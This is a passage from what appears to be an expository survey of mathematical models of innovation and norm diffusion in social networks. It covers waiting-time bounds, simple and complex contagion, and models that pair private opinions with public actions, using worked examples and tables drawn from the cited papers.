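Researchers rarely know the whole network, and it changes while an innovation is spreading. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, looked for a maximum waiting time that would hold whatever the network. They found that the innovation takes fewer than 80 rounds on average to spread widely, under these conditions:

- The innovation's advantage is at least 150%, so matching on it is worth at least two and a half times as much as matching on the status quo.
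- People with no adopting contacts adopt at least 5% of the time.
- The chance of a mistake depends on the share of a person's contacts who have adopted, not on how many contacts they have.
- Everyone has at least one contact.

An option has "spread widely" when its adopters first have half of all contacts, so people with many contacts count for more. In a star network, where one central person is linked to everyone else and there are no other links, that person alone has half of all contacts.

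The proof uses the curve F(x) from the well-mixed case. In a network, some people see many adopters and others see none, but if each person is weighted by their number of contacts, the average share they see equals the share of adopters, x. The bound comes from the highest straight line that ends at F(1) and never rises above the curve. However the adopters are arranged, the average chance of adopting is at least the height of this line at x. For α = 1.5 and a 5% error rate, the line runs from 0.030 to 0.999, so its midpoint is 0.5145. Adoption therefore grows by at least 0.0145 a round on average until it reaches one half, and the expected wait is at most 1/0.0145, or about 69 rounds.

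At a 5% error rate, any advantage above 83% guarantees some limit on how long the better option takes to win, but the limit is very long when the advantage is close to 83%. Kreindler and Young give the example of a communication technology twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and initially choose the option with the higher payoff nine times out of ten, the new technology would be in wide use within seven months.

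In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) extended the result from the share of contacts to the share of people. Their limit also covers networks in which influence goes only one way, networks that change over time, and several innovations competing at once. They replace the real population with a slower one that follows the straight line. For α = 1.5, a person revising their choice in this slower population has a 3% chance of tossing a coin that lands on the innovation 98% of the time, and otherwise copies a random contact. One can then trace each person's choice back through the people they copied to an original coin toss, without knowing the network.

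The next table applies both papers' formulas to a 5% error rate. It gives the maximum average number of rounds until adoption of the innovation reaches one half.

| Advantage α | Half of all contacts, any network (Kreindler and Young) | Half of all people, any network (Arieli and colleagues) | Half of all people, very large network with equal numbers of contacts (Arieli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
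| 1 | 181 | 999 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 418 | 24 |
| 2 | 52 | 317 | 18 |

These are worst cases, and the real wait can be much shorter. With α = 1.5, the well-mixed population needed only six or seven rounds.

No such limit exists if the curve F(x) dips below the line x × F(1), as it does for α = 0.5 in the earlier table. Arieli and colleagues showed that when everyone has the same number of contacts, the time to get past such a dip grows exponentially with that number. So an innovation that would stall in a dense network can spread quickly in a population of small, separate cliques.

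An innovation can lose its majority after reaching it. In a star network, the person in the centre can bring nearly everyone to the innovation and can also bring them back to the old option. The time before adoption drops below one half stays under a fixed limit, however large the star is. In large networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, the time before a substantial fall grows exponentially with the population.

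### Why the results do not conflict

Montanari and Saberi found that the innovation spreads extremely slowly on random networks, while Kreindler and Young found that it spreads quickly on every network. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how often people make mistakes and how large the innovation's advantage is.

Montanari and Saberi let mistakes become extremely rare, and their slow cases occur only when the advantage is small. Kreindler and Young keep the error rate fixed and require a large advantage. The well-mixed formula shows that these conditions are closely connected. The next table gives the advantage above which the trap disappears. At that threshold, the curve F(x) just touches the line F(x) = x.

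| Error rate when nobody has adopted | Advantage above which there is no trap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.74 |
| 2% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 6.1 |

When people deviate 10% of the time, almost any improvement spreads. When they deviate 1% of the time, an innovation spreads only if matching on it is worth about seven times as much as matching on the status quo. As the deviation rate approaches zero, the required advantage grows without limit, and Ellison's and Montanari and Saberi's conclusions apply to any ordinary innovation.

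The models also differ in how they treat hubs, people with many contacts. Montanari and Saberi add up payoffs over all contacts, so hubs make fewer mistakes. If someone with four contacts, none of whom has adopted, adopts 5% of the time, then in their model a hub with 36 contacts in the same position would adopt about once in 300 billion revisions. Kreindler and Young assume that the hub would also adopt 5% of the time. They argue that whatever makes a person deviate, such as a change of mood or circumstances, affects all of that person's dealings in the same period. That is reasonable for someone who is simply curious about a new program, but less so for someone who would lose 36 business partners by switching.

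So predicting how long an innovation will take requires estimating how often people deviate and how that depends on what they stand to lose, even with a map of the network.

### One exposure or several

Sociologists distinguish between simple contagion, where contact with one adopter can be enough, and complex contagion, where people need reinforcement from several. News and diseases spread by simple contagion. Behaviour that is risky or takes money or effort tends to spread by complex contagion. Long-distance links can slow its spread, because a single link to a distant group exposes people there to only one adopter.

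In the coordination game, the payoffs determine which kind of contagion occurs. One adopter among d contacts is enough for a person to adopt if 1/d is above the threshold 1/(2 + α), which means α > d − 2. With four contacts, α must be above 2, which is also the advantage at which the innovation could gain a foothold in a random network. With eight contacts, α must be above 6.

Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, found both kinds of contagion in a single model without building in either. Each person who revises their norm either copies a random contact or compares payoffs, and the probability of copying represents how conformist the society is. A connected group of 10% starts with the new norm and everyone else with the old one. The researchers varied the share of links in a small-world network that go to random people instead of near neighbours.

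When the new norm was much more convenient and conformism was low, adding random links sped up its spread, as in simple contagion. When it was only slightly more convenient, a few random links helped, but more of them slowed it down again. This is the pattern of complex contagion, in which some random links carry the norm to new parts of the network, but too many break up the local groups that reinforce it.

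In simulations, more conformist populations took longer to reach a critical mass but then completed the change faster, because the remaining people copied the majority. In less conformist populations, the norm started spreading sooner, but people switched back and forth for longer before everyone settled on it. Lorenzetti and colleagues caution that similar patterns in real data would not prove that people behave this way.

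### Long quiet periods and sudden change

Adoption can start slowly and then rise rapidly without any outside event. This happens even in the well-mixed game when the advantage is just large enough to remove the trap. At a 5% error rate and α = 0.8, adoption takes about 30 rounds to reach 50%. It stays between 10% and 20% for about 21 of those rounds, because F(x) is only slightly above x there, and then goes from 30% to 50% in little more than one round. An observer at round 15 could easily conclude that the innovation had failed.

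Wang, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Dynamical Model for Incubation—Outbreak Transitions in Social Norm Diffusion*, obtained a more extreme version without any payoffs. Their population consists of people who do not support a new norm, people who support it silently and people who speak up for it. Advocates convert non-supporters and encourage silent supporters to speak, but they also tire and fall silent. Nobody who has become a supporter changes back. Let x be the share of all supporters, y the share of advocates, m the rate at which advocates mobilise silent supporters and g the rate at which they tire, both measured relative to the rate of conversion. Then

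- support grows at the rate (1 − x)y, and
- advocacy grows at the rate m(x − y)y − gy.

Advocacy increases only if the share of silent supporters, x − y, is above g/m. If g is at least as large as m, it never is, so advocacy always dies out. If m is larger than g, the result depends on the starting point.

For example, let m = 1 and g = 0.5, and suppose that all of the first supporters are advocates. If they make up 11% of the population, advocacy dies out and leaves about 40% of people as silent supporters. If they make up 12%, advocacy falls below 1% after about 12 units of time and stays there for roughly 125, reaching a low of about 0.14% of the population. Meanwhile, enough people become supporters for advocacy to recover, and eventually everyone supports the norm and half of them speak up for it. Wang, Cianfanelli and colleagues proved that this quiet period lasts longer the closer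 the starting point is to the boundary between success and failure, with no upper limit.

The quiet period here is a property of the whole population, whereas Duanmu and Chai (2025), in *Modelling innovation adoption spreading in complex networks*, give each person an incubation stage between hearing of an innovation and deciding whether to adopt it.

The two kinds of quiet period would look the same in a graph of public behaviour. In the coordination game, people keep the status quo because they would not yet gain by switching, while in the model of advocates and silent supporters, private support grows throughout the quiet period. Telling them apart requires data on what people think as well as what they do.

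## Opinions and actions as separate variables

Two groups of friends might all use the same old messaging program. Everyone in the first group thinks it is the best program available, while everyone in the second would rather use a rival. A model that records only actions assigns −1 to everyone in both groups. But the second group might leave within weeks if a few members went first, while the first group probably would not.

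The advantage α does not solve this problem. It is the same fixed number for everyone, so nobody in the model can be persuaded of anything or come to like what they are used to. One remedy is to give each person a private preference, as Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy did in a model of unpopular norms, but the preferences in their model never change.

People's preferences change partly in response to what others do. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues, 2022) cites research on policymakers who changed their attitudes to work-oriented reforms after seeing the effects in other regions. Opinions also change actions, as when teachers change how they teach after forming an opinion about which method works better. A model of both processes needs separate variables for each person's opinion and action, and a rule for how each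 affects the other.

### Reading the action off the opinion

The simplest such rule is that people do whatever they think best. *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (Martins, 2007) uses this rule in a model known as CODA. Each person has a degree of belief that option A is better than option B, and chooses A if that belief is above 50%. People see their neighbours' choices but not the beliefs behind them. They treat each choice they see as evidence and update their own belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

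Suppose people assume that anyone picks the better option 70% of the time. Seeing a neighbour choose A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Someone who gave A a 40% chance of being better now gives it 61% and switches to A. If they see another neighbour choose A, their belief rises to 78%, and they would have to see two neighbours choose B before switching back.

Martins simulated 2,500 people on a square grid, all of whom started with confidence close enough to 50% that one observation could change their mind. They soon formed regions that agreed on A or on B. After an average of 800 revisions each, many people were so certain that they would have had to see the other option chosen about 800 times before switching. On a straight border between regions, a person has three neighbours who agree with them and one who doesn't, so even there people tend to become more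 certain. They become this certain because they count a neighbour's repeated choice as new evidence every time.

*An Opinion Dynamics Model for the Diffusion of Innovations* (Martins, Pereira and Vicente, 2008) applies the model to new products. Someone who doesn't use a new product may never have tried it, so their choice is weak evidence against it. In this version, a non-adopter's weight as evidence therefore starts at zero and grows over a "novelty period". If a non-adopter on the grid has one neighbour who has adopted and three who haven't, their belief moves away from the innovation once each non-adopter counts for more than a third as much as an adopter, and the innovation stops spreading there. In the simulations, a longer novelty period led to more adopters in the end.

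In a CODA model, an innovation can stall only among people who believe it is worse. Anyone who comes to favour it adopts it by definition, so an unpopular norm cannot occur. People also learn nothing from conversation, because they see only each other's actions. Aghbolagh and colleagues criticise both assumptions.

In CODA, people infer others' opinions by assuming that everyone acts on their real beliefs, which is always true in the model. Under an unpopular norm, the same assumption is wrong and can lead to pluralistic ignorance, a widespread mistaken belief about what other members of the group privately think.

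Ye and colleagues describe another family of models, in which people have a private opinion and may express a different one. People in these models never choose between two actions.

### The two-layer model

Zino and colleagues place the same people on two networks, an influence layer where they see each other's actions and a communication layer where they share opinions. A person may tell only a few close friends that they dislike a custom while seeing hundreds of people follow it. They may also discuss it with a friend abroad whose behaviour they never see. In most of the simulations, people average four contacts on the communication layer and eight on the influence layer.

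At each step, one person picked at random revises both their opinion and their action. Their new opinion is

A person's updated opinion is (1 − μ) × (the average opinion of their contacts on the communication layer) + μ × (the average action of their contacts on the influence layer), so a larger μ gives more weight to contacts' actions and less to their opinions.

The person's susceptibility, μ (mu), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that they give to other people's observed actions when forming their opinion. Adopters count as +1 and non-adopters as −1, so the average action of the person's contacts is 2p − 1, where p is the share who have adopted.

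For example, suppose a person's four friends have opinions of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, which average 0.2. The person also sees the actions of eight people, of whom one has adopted the innovation (+1) and seven have not (−1), so the average action is −0.75. If the weight on actions, μ, is 0.1, the person's new opinion is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.11, so they still lean towards the innovation. If μ is 0.5, their new opinion is about −0.28. The opinion turns negative once μ is above about 0.21.

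When μ = 0, people only average each other's opinions, as in a classic model that J. R. P. French and M. H. DeGroot developed between the 1950s and the 1970s. A person's own earlier opinion counts only if the modeller gives it a weight in the average. Otherwise, someone who revises their opinion replaces it entirely with a mixture of the opinions and actions around them.

The action depends on two payoffs. With y for the person's current opinion, Zino and colleagues set them at

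- π₊ = λy/2 + (1 − λ)(1 + α)p for the innovation, and
- π₋ = −λy/2 + (1 − λ)(1 − p) for the status quo.

Commitment, λ (lambda), is how much weight a person gives their own opinion, relative to matching others, when choosing an action. It also lies between 0 and 1. The terms multiplied by 1 − λ are the payoffs of the ordinary coordination game. The other term rewards people for doing what they favour and penalises them by the same amount for doing the opposite.

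Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the gain from adopting:

λy + (1 − λ)((2 + α)p − 1).

The person then follows the logit rule, adopting with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gain)). They use the opinion they held before this revision, so a change of opinion affects their action only the next time they revise.

The innovator follows the same equations as everyone else, but with extreme parameter values. A commitment of 1 and unlimited rationality keep their action fixed, while a susceptibility of 0 and full weight on their own earlier opinion keep their opinion fixed.

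### How an opinion shifts the threshold

Under best response, a person adopts when the gain is above zero. Dividing the gain by 1 − λ and solving for p gives

p > (1 − λy/(1 − λ)) / (2 + α).

This is the earlier adoption threshold with one extra term. A favourable opinion lowers the threshold and an unfavourable one raises it. A neutral opinion leaves it at 1/(2 + α), regardless of the person's commitment. The next table, for α = 0.5, shows how many of eight contacts must have adopted before a best-responder adopts.

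| Commitment λ | Full supporter of the innovation (y = 1) | Full opponent (y = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 0 | Never adopts |

At λ = 0.16, the supporter's threshold is 32% and the opponent's is 48%, compared with 40% for someone without an opinion. Out of eight people, the supporter needs three adopters, while the opponent and the person without an opinion both need four, because the thresholds round up to whole people.

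The logit rule turns these differences into probabilities. The next table keeps λ = 0.16 and α = 0.5 and sets β = 20.

| Adopters among eight contacts | Gain from adopting, supporter | Chance of adopting, supporter (y = 1) | Chance, neutral person (y = 0) | Chance, opponent (y = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.68 | 1 in a million | 5 in 100 million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.02% | 1 in 100,000 | 4 in 10 million |
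| 2 | −0.16 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 90% | 26% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 73% |

A person who fully supports the innovation but sees nobody using it adopts only about once in a million revisions, because their opinion is worth 0.16 and matching eight contacts on the status quo is worth 0.84. This rate is 600 times as high as in the ordinary coordination game with the same β, but it still means that the person practically never adopts. If everyone were in this position, a survey would find unanimous support for an innovation that nobody used.

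A supporter's chance of adopting rises from 4% with two adopters around them to 90% with three. A favourable opinion therefore matters most for people who already have some adopters around them. With no adopters it is too weak to matter, and with four or more almost everyone except an opponent adopts anyway.

### When opinion alone decides

If commitment is high enough, other people's actions no longer affect the choice. For someone with no adopting contacts, p = 0 and the gain is λy − (1 − λ). This is above zero when λ(1 + y) > 1, and so

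λ > 1/(1 + y).

Even a person with the strongest opinion, y = 1, needs a commitment above one half to adopt alone. At y = 0.5 the threshold rises to two thirds, and a neutral person never adopts alone, however committed they are. A single adopting contact, who can be the innovator, lowers these thresholds.

The same reasoning gives the condition for keeping the status quo when everyone else has adopted. With p = 1, the gain is λy + (1 − λ)(1 + α). It is below zero when λ(1 + α − y) > 1 + α, which means

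λ > (1 + α)/(1 + α − y),

where y is negative. The formula that Zino and colleagues print for this case is (2 + α)/(2 + α − y), which is larger. For a full opponent with α = 0.5, the algebra gives 0.6 and the printed formula 0.71.

An opponent with a commitment of 0.65, which lies between the two values, stays even if all of its contacts have adopted, because adopting yields −0.325 + 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.2 and staying yields 0.325. The printed condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary. The discrepancy does not affect the model's payoffs or the simulations based on them.

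A supporter needs a commitment of 0.5 to adopt alone, while an opponent needs 0.6 to hold out alone, because the opponent gives up the chance to match others on the better option, which is worth 1 + α. At α = 3, holding out alone takes a commitment above 0.8.

CODA's rule for choosing an action is the extreme case of this model in which λ = 1 and β is unlimited. People then always do what they favour, so nobody can privately support the innovation for long without adopting it. When λ is below one half, a person can favour one option but reliably choose the other because too few others choose the first.

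### One payoff for both

In the two-layer model, opinions and actions follow different rules. This makes the model hard to analyse, and most of Zino and colleagues' findings come from simulations. Aghbolagh and colleagues rebuilt it as a single game in which each person chooses an action and an opinion together, so that mathematicians can apply existing tools for coordination games.

Modelling opinion formation as a game requires a payoff for holding an opinion. Suppose a person loses payoff in proportion to the average squared distance between their opinion and their contacts' opinions. The average of the contacts' opinions minimises this loss, so the French–DeGroot averaging rule is a best response. The payoff is a way to express the averaging rule as a game, and people need not actually choose their opinions for a reward.

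Let x be the person's action, y their opinion, a the weight of actions and b the weight of opinions, both between 0 and 1. The full payoff is

- a(1 − b) times the payoff from the coordination game,
- minus ½b(1 − a) times the average squared distance from contacts' opinions,
- minus ½ab(x − y)².

The last term represents self-consistency. It penalises people for acting against their own opinion, and it is what connects the two choices.

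Aghbolagh and colleagues write λ for a and β for b, although three of them had used λ for commitment and β for rationality in the two-layer model. Among later papers, *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2022 meanings. Ye and colleagues use λ for self-consistency. *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas* (Davidson, Zino and colleagues, 2026) does the same and also uses α as a weight.

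| Letter | Zino and colleagues | Aghbolagh and colleagues, Liang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Advantage of the innovation | Advantage of the innovation | Advantage of the innovation | Weight of actions |
| β | Rationality | Weight of opinions (b) | Weight of other people's opinions | Weight of opinions |
| λ | Commitment to one's own opinion | Weight of actions (a) | Weight of self-consistency | Weight of self-consistency |

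Raising λ makes people act more on their opinions in the two-layer model but less on them in the 2022 model, so a reader who misses this difference can interpret the effect of λ backwards.

To find the best response, fix the action first. If Y is the average opinion of the person's contacts, the best opinion to go with action x is

y = (1 − a)Y + ax.

It lies between what the contacts think and what the person does. Putting this back into the payoff and comparing the two actions shows that the person adopts when

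a(1 − b)((2 + α)p − 1) + 2ab(1 − a)Y > 0.

Dividing by a and solving for p gives

p > (1 − 2b(1 − a)Y/(1 − b)) / (2 + α).

This threshold has the same form as the one in the two-layer model, but it shifts with the opinions of the person's contacts instead of the person's own. With a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and α = 0.5, a person whose contacts have an average opinion of 0.5 has a threshold of 24% instead of 40%, so two adopters among eight equally weighted contacts are enough.

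In the two-layer model, a person's opinion responds to what other people do, whereas in the 2022 model it responds to what the person does, and other people's actions affect it only by changing that person's own action. If the person with a threshold of 24% sees just one adopter, they keep the status quo and their opinion becomes 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, so they oppose the innovation although their friends favour it.

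This makes an unpopular norm hard to sustain. Suppose everyone keeps the status quo, everyone's opinion is 0.6 and a = 0.1. If they all revise at once in each round, the average opinion turns against the innovation in the fifth round and then approaches −1. To prevent this, the model needs either committed supporters or an optional fourth term for prejudice, which comes from a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen and pulls people back towards their initial opinions. If the initial opinion of 0.6 has the same weight as the contacts' opinions, the average settles at 0.31. With b = 0.3, still nobody adopts the innovation, so the norm persists and stays unpopular.

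Another drawback of the 2022 payoff is that its three weights depend on only two numbers, so a modeller cannot raise the weight of self-consistency without changing the others. Ye and colleagues give each term its own weight. If O is the weight of other people's opinions and S is the weight of self-consistency, contacts' opinions affect the action with strength 2OS/(O + S). This is zero if either weight is zero, so contacts can persuade a person to act differently only if that person listens to them and also wants to act on their own beliefs.

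### Why play settles down

Aghbolagh and colleagues proved that under best response, this game always settles at an equilibrium. Like Blume's analysis of the coordination game, their proof uses a potential. Matching actions raise the potential, while differences between contacts' opinions and gaps between a person's own action and opinion lower it. The potential rises whenever someone's revision raises their own payoff, though not always by a proportional amount.

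The proof shows that each change of action raises the potential by at least a fixed amount. Since the potential has a maximum, people can change their actions only a limited number of times. Once actions stop changing, opinions converge to their only resting point.

Aghbolagh and colleagues show that the result is a Nash equilibrium in which actions stop changing after a finite time and opinions converge gradually. Opinions close to their resting point no longer move enough to change anyone's best response, so a long drift in opinions can't eventually make somebody change their action.

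The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone has the same weights a and b.
- Each link is equally strong in both directions.
- Everyone gives some weight to their own current action, which acts like a habit.
- There is a period within which everyone revises at least once.

The requirement that links be equally strong in both directions excludes a celebrity whom thousands of people imitate but who takes no notice of them. The proof also doesn't establish which equilibrium the population will reach. Two populations with the same starting point can end up in different equilibria if their members revise in a different order.

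Liang and colleagues extended the result to people who prefer to act differently from others, as when choosing between two restaurants or two roads that become less attractive when crowded. In their model, people are still drawn toward others' opinions, so a person may accept a friend's view that a restaurant is good but avoid it because it is full. People's choices settle down in this case too.

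### Groups that stay divided

The population can settle into a polarised equilibrium, in which two groups each use and favour a different option. Many opinion models need hostility between groups, or a bias towards evidence that confirms existing views, to produce a lasting split. Aghbolagh and colleagues produced one with only coordination and averaging. They assumed that neither option has an advantage (α = 0), that nobody has a prejudice and that the two layers are identical.

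Suppose everyone gives a share h of their weight to their own group and the rest to the other group. If h is above one half, there is an equilibrium in which the groups' opinions are +Y* and −Y*, where

Y* = a / (1 − (1 − a)(2h − 1)).

With h = 0.9, opinions settle at ±0.88 when a = 0.6 but at ±0.36 when a = 0.1, because people who give less weight to actions are drawn further towards the opinions of the other group.

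Aghbolagh and colleagues also worked out when a population that starts divided is certain to stay divided. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this is guaranteed if every member gives at least 65% of their weight to their own group. In the coordination game without opinions, Morris's condition for α = 0 is only 50%. The stricter condition covers the worst case, in which the other group holds its opinions as strongly as possible and a person's own group is nearly neutral. The required share rises as opinions gain weight and falls as actions gain weight.

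This condition is sufficient for a split but not necessary. In one simulation, Aghbolagh and colleagues linked two groups of ten people by only two ties and gave a few members actions or opinions that did not fit their group. The proof assumes that links are equally strong in both directions. These were not, but the population still settled into two opposed camps.

The two triangles joined by a single link, between Cleo and Dan, show the effect of including opinions. Ana, Ben and Cleo have adopted the innovation, and Dan, Eva and Finn have not. Everyone weights their contacts equally, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Cleo and Dan each give two thirds of their weight to their own triangle, just above the required 65%. Ana's and Ben's opinions settle at 0.94 and Cleo's at 0.75, while Eva's and Finn's settle at −0.94 and Dan's at −0.75.

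Without opinions, this split lasts only while α is at most 1. Here, the average opinion of Dan's three contacts is −0.375, which raises the limit to 1.9. Dan stays with the status quo even if matching on the innovation is worth two and a half times as much, and all three members of the triangle prefer the worse option.

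## Which outcome arises, and when

In the two-layer model, the same innovation can take over a population, gain approval without being widely used, or gain neither approval nor wide use. Zino and colleagues distinguish these outcomes using two averages over the whole population, each ranging from −1 to +1.

| Outcome | Average action | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm shift | Close to +1 | Above 0 |
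| Unpopular norm | Close to −1 | Above 0 |
| Popular disadvantageous norm | Close to −1 | Below 0 |

An average can hide a divided population. If 60 of 200 people fully support the innovation (+1) and the other 140 mildly prefer the status quo (−0.4), the average opinion is +0.02. The table classes the status quo here as an unpopular norm, although 70% of the people prefer it.

In the simulations, the innovation's advantage is α = 0.5 and rationality is β = 20. The 200 people average eight contacts on the influence layer and four on the communication layer, and both layers have the same network type. Everyone except the innovator starts on the status quo with the same commitment λ and susceptibility μ. A run lasts 4n² steps for n people, so each person revises about 800 times. Zino and colleagues repeated each combination of λ and μ 100 times.

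### What best-responders need

If people always follow best response, a paradigm shift cannot begin when even full supporters (people with an opinion of +1) would not adopt while the innovator is the only adopter. Somebody has to adopt at that stage for a shift to begin, and nobody has more reason to do so than a full supporter.

A supporter who has no link to the innovator sees no adopters, and adopts alone only if λ is above one half.

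A supporter with d contacts, one of whom is the innovator, sees a share of adopters of 1/d. Their gain is

λ + (1 − λ)((2 + α)/d − 1).

Multiplying by d and collecting the terms in λ turns this into

λ(2d − 2 − α) − (d − 2 − α).

This is negative when λ is below (d − 2 − α)/(2d − 2 − α), which Zino and colleagues write as

λ* = 1/2 − (2 + α)/(4d − 4 − 2α).

The value of λ* is always below one half, so the innovator's contacts are the easiest to win over. It also rises with d, so the easiest of these contacts to win over is the one with the fewest contacts. If λ is too low for that person, nobody moves first, and the average action stays at −0.99 forever. This condition on λ applies only if α is below d − 2, because otherwise a single adopting contact is enough to win over a full supporter, however low their commitment.

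| Fewest contacts among the innovator's contacts, d | λ* for α = 0.5 | λ* for α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.273 | No minimum |
| 8 | 0.407 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 0.458 | 0.429 |
| 36 | 0.482 | 0.471 |

Commitment above λ* makes a shift possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose commitment λ is 0.3 and the innovator's only contact has four contacts. That contact adopts once their opinion is favourable enough. If the next person has 20 contacts, they would need a commitment of 0.467 to adopt, so the innovation stops there.

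The condition is also sufficient when everyone has the same number of contacts, both layers are connected and μ = 0. The innovator then eventually brings every opinion close to +1, and each new adopter's contacts adopt too, because they are in the same position as the innovator's contacts were. With eight contacts each, best-responders therefore end in an unpopular norm below λ = 0.407 and in a paradigm shift above it.

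### When people's opinions ignore what others do

With μ = 0, a popular disadvantageous norm cannot last, because opinion always comes to favor the innovation eventually, but people's actions may not follow. Zino and colleagues estimated the commitment at which the outcome changes by finding where the final share of adopters varied most between the 100 runs. If each run ends with either almost no adopters or almost everyone adopting, this variation is largest when half the runs end each way. So the estimated threshold is roughly the commitment at which half the runs produce a paradigm shift within 800 revisions per person.

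| Network | λ* for best-responders | Estimated threshold, 8 contacts on average | Estimated threshold, 16 contacts on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 0.407 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 0.323 (average over networks) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Small-world | 0.397 (average over networks) | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Scale-free | At least 0.273 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The estimated thresholds are all well below λ*. For adoption to spread among best-responders, one adopting contact must be enough to make adopting the better choice. People who follow the logit rule sometimes adopt too early, and if a few of them do so near each other, the next person may see enough adopters for adopting to be the better choice. At λ = 0.16, a full supporter with eight contacts needs only three of them to have adopted.

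This explains why noise lowers the threshold, but the drop is larger than the published formula predicts. In a random regular network at λ = 0.16, a full supporter whose only adopting contact is the innovator adopts about once in 4,200 revisions. The innovator's eight contacts together revise about 6,400 times in a run, so one or two of them adopt, and each almost certainly goes back at the next revision. A second person adopts before the first goes back in only about one run in fifty, which is still short of the three adopters a supporter needs. Almost no run should therefore end in a shift, yet the estimated threshold implies that about half did.

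Some small-world runs shifted even at λ = 0, where someone with one adopter among eight contacts adopts about once in a million revisions. A rough calculation that ignores who is linked to whom gives a threshold of 0.16 when β is about 6, not 20. The simulations may therefore have contained more randomness than the formula implies. If β were 20, the thresholds would be closer to λ*, and unpopular norms would last over a wider range of commitment. The comparison between networks is probably more reliable than the thresholds.

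The small-world and scale-free networks had the lowest thresholds. In a small-world network, adopters in a cluster can keep each other using the innovation. In one run at λ = 0.1, adoption rose in steps, with long pauses while adopters were still a minority. Zino and colleagues suspect that whole clusters adopted one after another. In the scale-free networks, the innovator is the first person in the network, so they are nearly always a hub, linked to many people who have few other contacts.

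Doubling the contacts on the influence layer raised every threshold, because each adopter then made up a smaller share of a person's contacts. Thresholds rose by about 10% in Erdős–Rényi networks, 19% in random regular networks, 50% in scale-free networks, and more than 100% in small-world networks. With 16 contacts each, the four types differed much less.

The change from one outcome to the other was abrupt in random regular and scale-free networks. In the other two types, some runs shifted and others did not over a range of commitment. Zino and colleagues attribute this to the innovator's number of contacts, which varies from one generated network to the next in these two types.

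### When people's opinions follow what others do

If μ is above zero, people's opinions also respond to the actions they see, and at first nearly all of those actions follow the status quo. The innovator may then be unable to win over opinion. The next table gives the results for random regular networks.

| Susceptibility μ | Low commitment | Medium commitment | High commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
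| Below 0.0032 | Unpopular norm | Unpopular norm or paradigm shift | Paradigm shift |
| 0.0032 to 0.007 | Popular disadvantageous norm | Unpopular norm | Paradigm shift |
| Above 0.007 | Popular disadvantageous norm | Popular disadvantageous norm | Popular disadvantageous norm |

In small-world networks, commitment (λ) no longer affects the outcome once it is above 0.25. Above that level, a paradigm shift follows if μ is below 0.003, an unpopular norm if μ is between 0.003 and 0.004, and a popular disadvantageous norm if μ is higher. At μ = 0.005, a random regular network can still shift if people are committed enough, but in a small-world network with λ above 0.25, people keep the status quo and like it.

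Clustering therefore helps the innovation when μ is very small and hinders it when μ is larger. Zino, Ye and Cao had already described this reversal in *A novel framework to capture the coevolution of opinions and decisions* (2020). When μ is close to zero, everyone eventually comes to favour the innovation, and clusters help people act on that opinion together. When μ is higher, the innovator may persuade only their own cluster. People in other clusters hear mostly from each other and see only the status quo, so they keep preferring it.

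These values of μ are tiny. At 0.007, people give only 0.7% of the weight to other people's actions and the rest to their opinions, yet the innovation always fails. Sharing opinions mostly circulates existing ones, while the actions push nearly everyone towards the status quo at every revision, and only one person pushes the other way.

### Why one innovator matters less in a larger population

Zino and colleagues used the same population size in all these simulations. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, indicates that the boundary at 0.0032 depends on population size.

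Suppose there are n people, each with four contacts on the communication layer, and everyone except the innovator keeps the status quo. Let Y be their average opinion. Consider how the sum of all their opinions changes in one round, in which each person revises once on average:

- When ordinary people share opinions among themselves, the sum stays the same, because each person's opinion has a weight of one quarter for each of four contacts.
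- The innovator's four contacts each give a weight of one quarter to the innovator's opinion of +1, but the innovator takes no notice of theirs. This raises the sum by 1 − C, where C is the average opinion of those four contacts. The increase is never more than 2, however many people there are.
- The actions people see are nearly all −1. They lower each person's opinion by about μ(1 + Y), and so lower the sum by about nμ(1 + Y).

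Opinion is evenly balanced when Y = 0 and the last two effects cancel, which gives

μ = (1 − C)/n.

To find C, note that a contact of the innovator has three other contacts, each of whom has three more. In a large random network, the difference between a person's opinion and the average shrinks to a third with each link away from the innovator. The innovator's own contacts are then a third of the way from the average to +1, so C = 1/3 when Y = 0. The boundary is

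μ = 2/(3n).

For 200 people this is 0.0033, and the simulations gave 0.0032. The result does not depend on β because everyone is still on the status quo at this boundary.

The theory of random walks leads to the same conclusion. A walk starts at any person and moves at each step to a random contact of the current person until it reaches the innovator. *Analytical results for the distribution of cover times of random walks* (2021) reports that the average number of steps to a given person grows in proportion to the size of the network. *Return probabilities and hitting times of random walks on sparse Erdos-Renyi graphs* (2009) reports that this average hardly depends on the starting point in a random regular network. If everyone has four contacts, the walk takes about 1.5n steps on average. A person's opinion depends on whether the walk reaches the innovator before it stops at an observed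 action, which happens with probability μ at each step. The two outcomes are equally likely when μ is 1/(1.5n), the boundary above.

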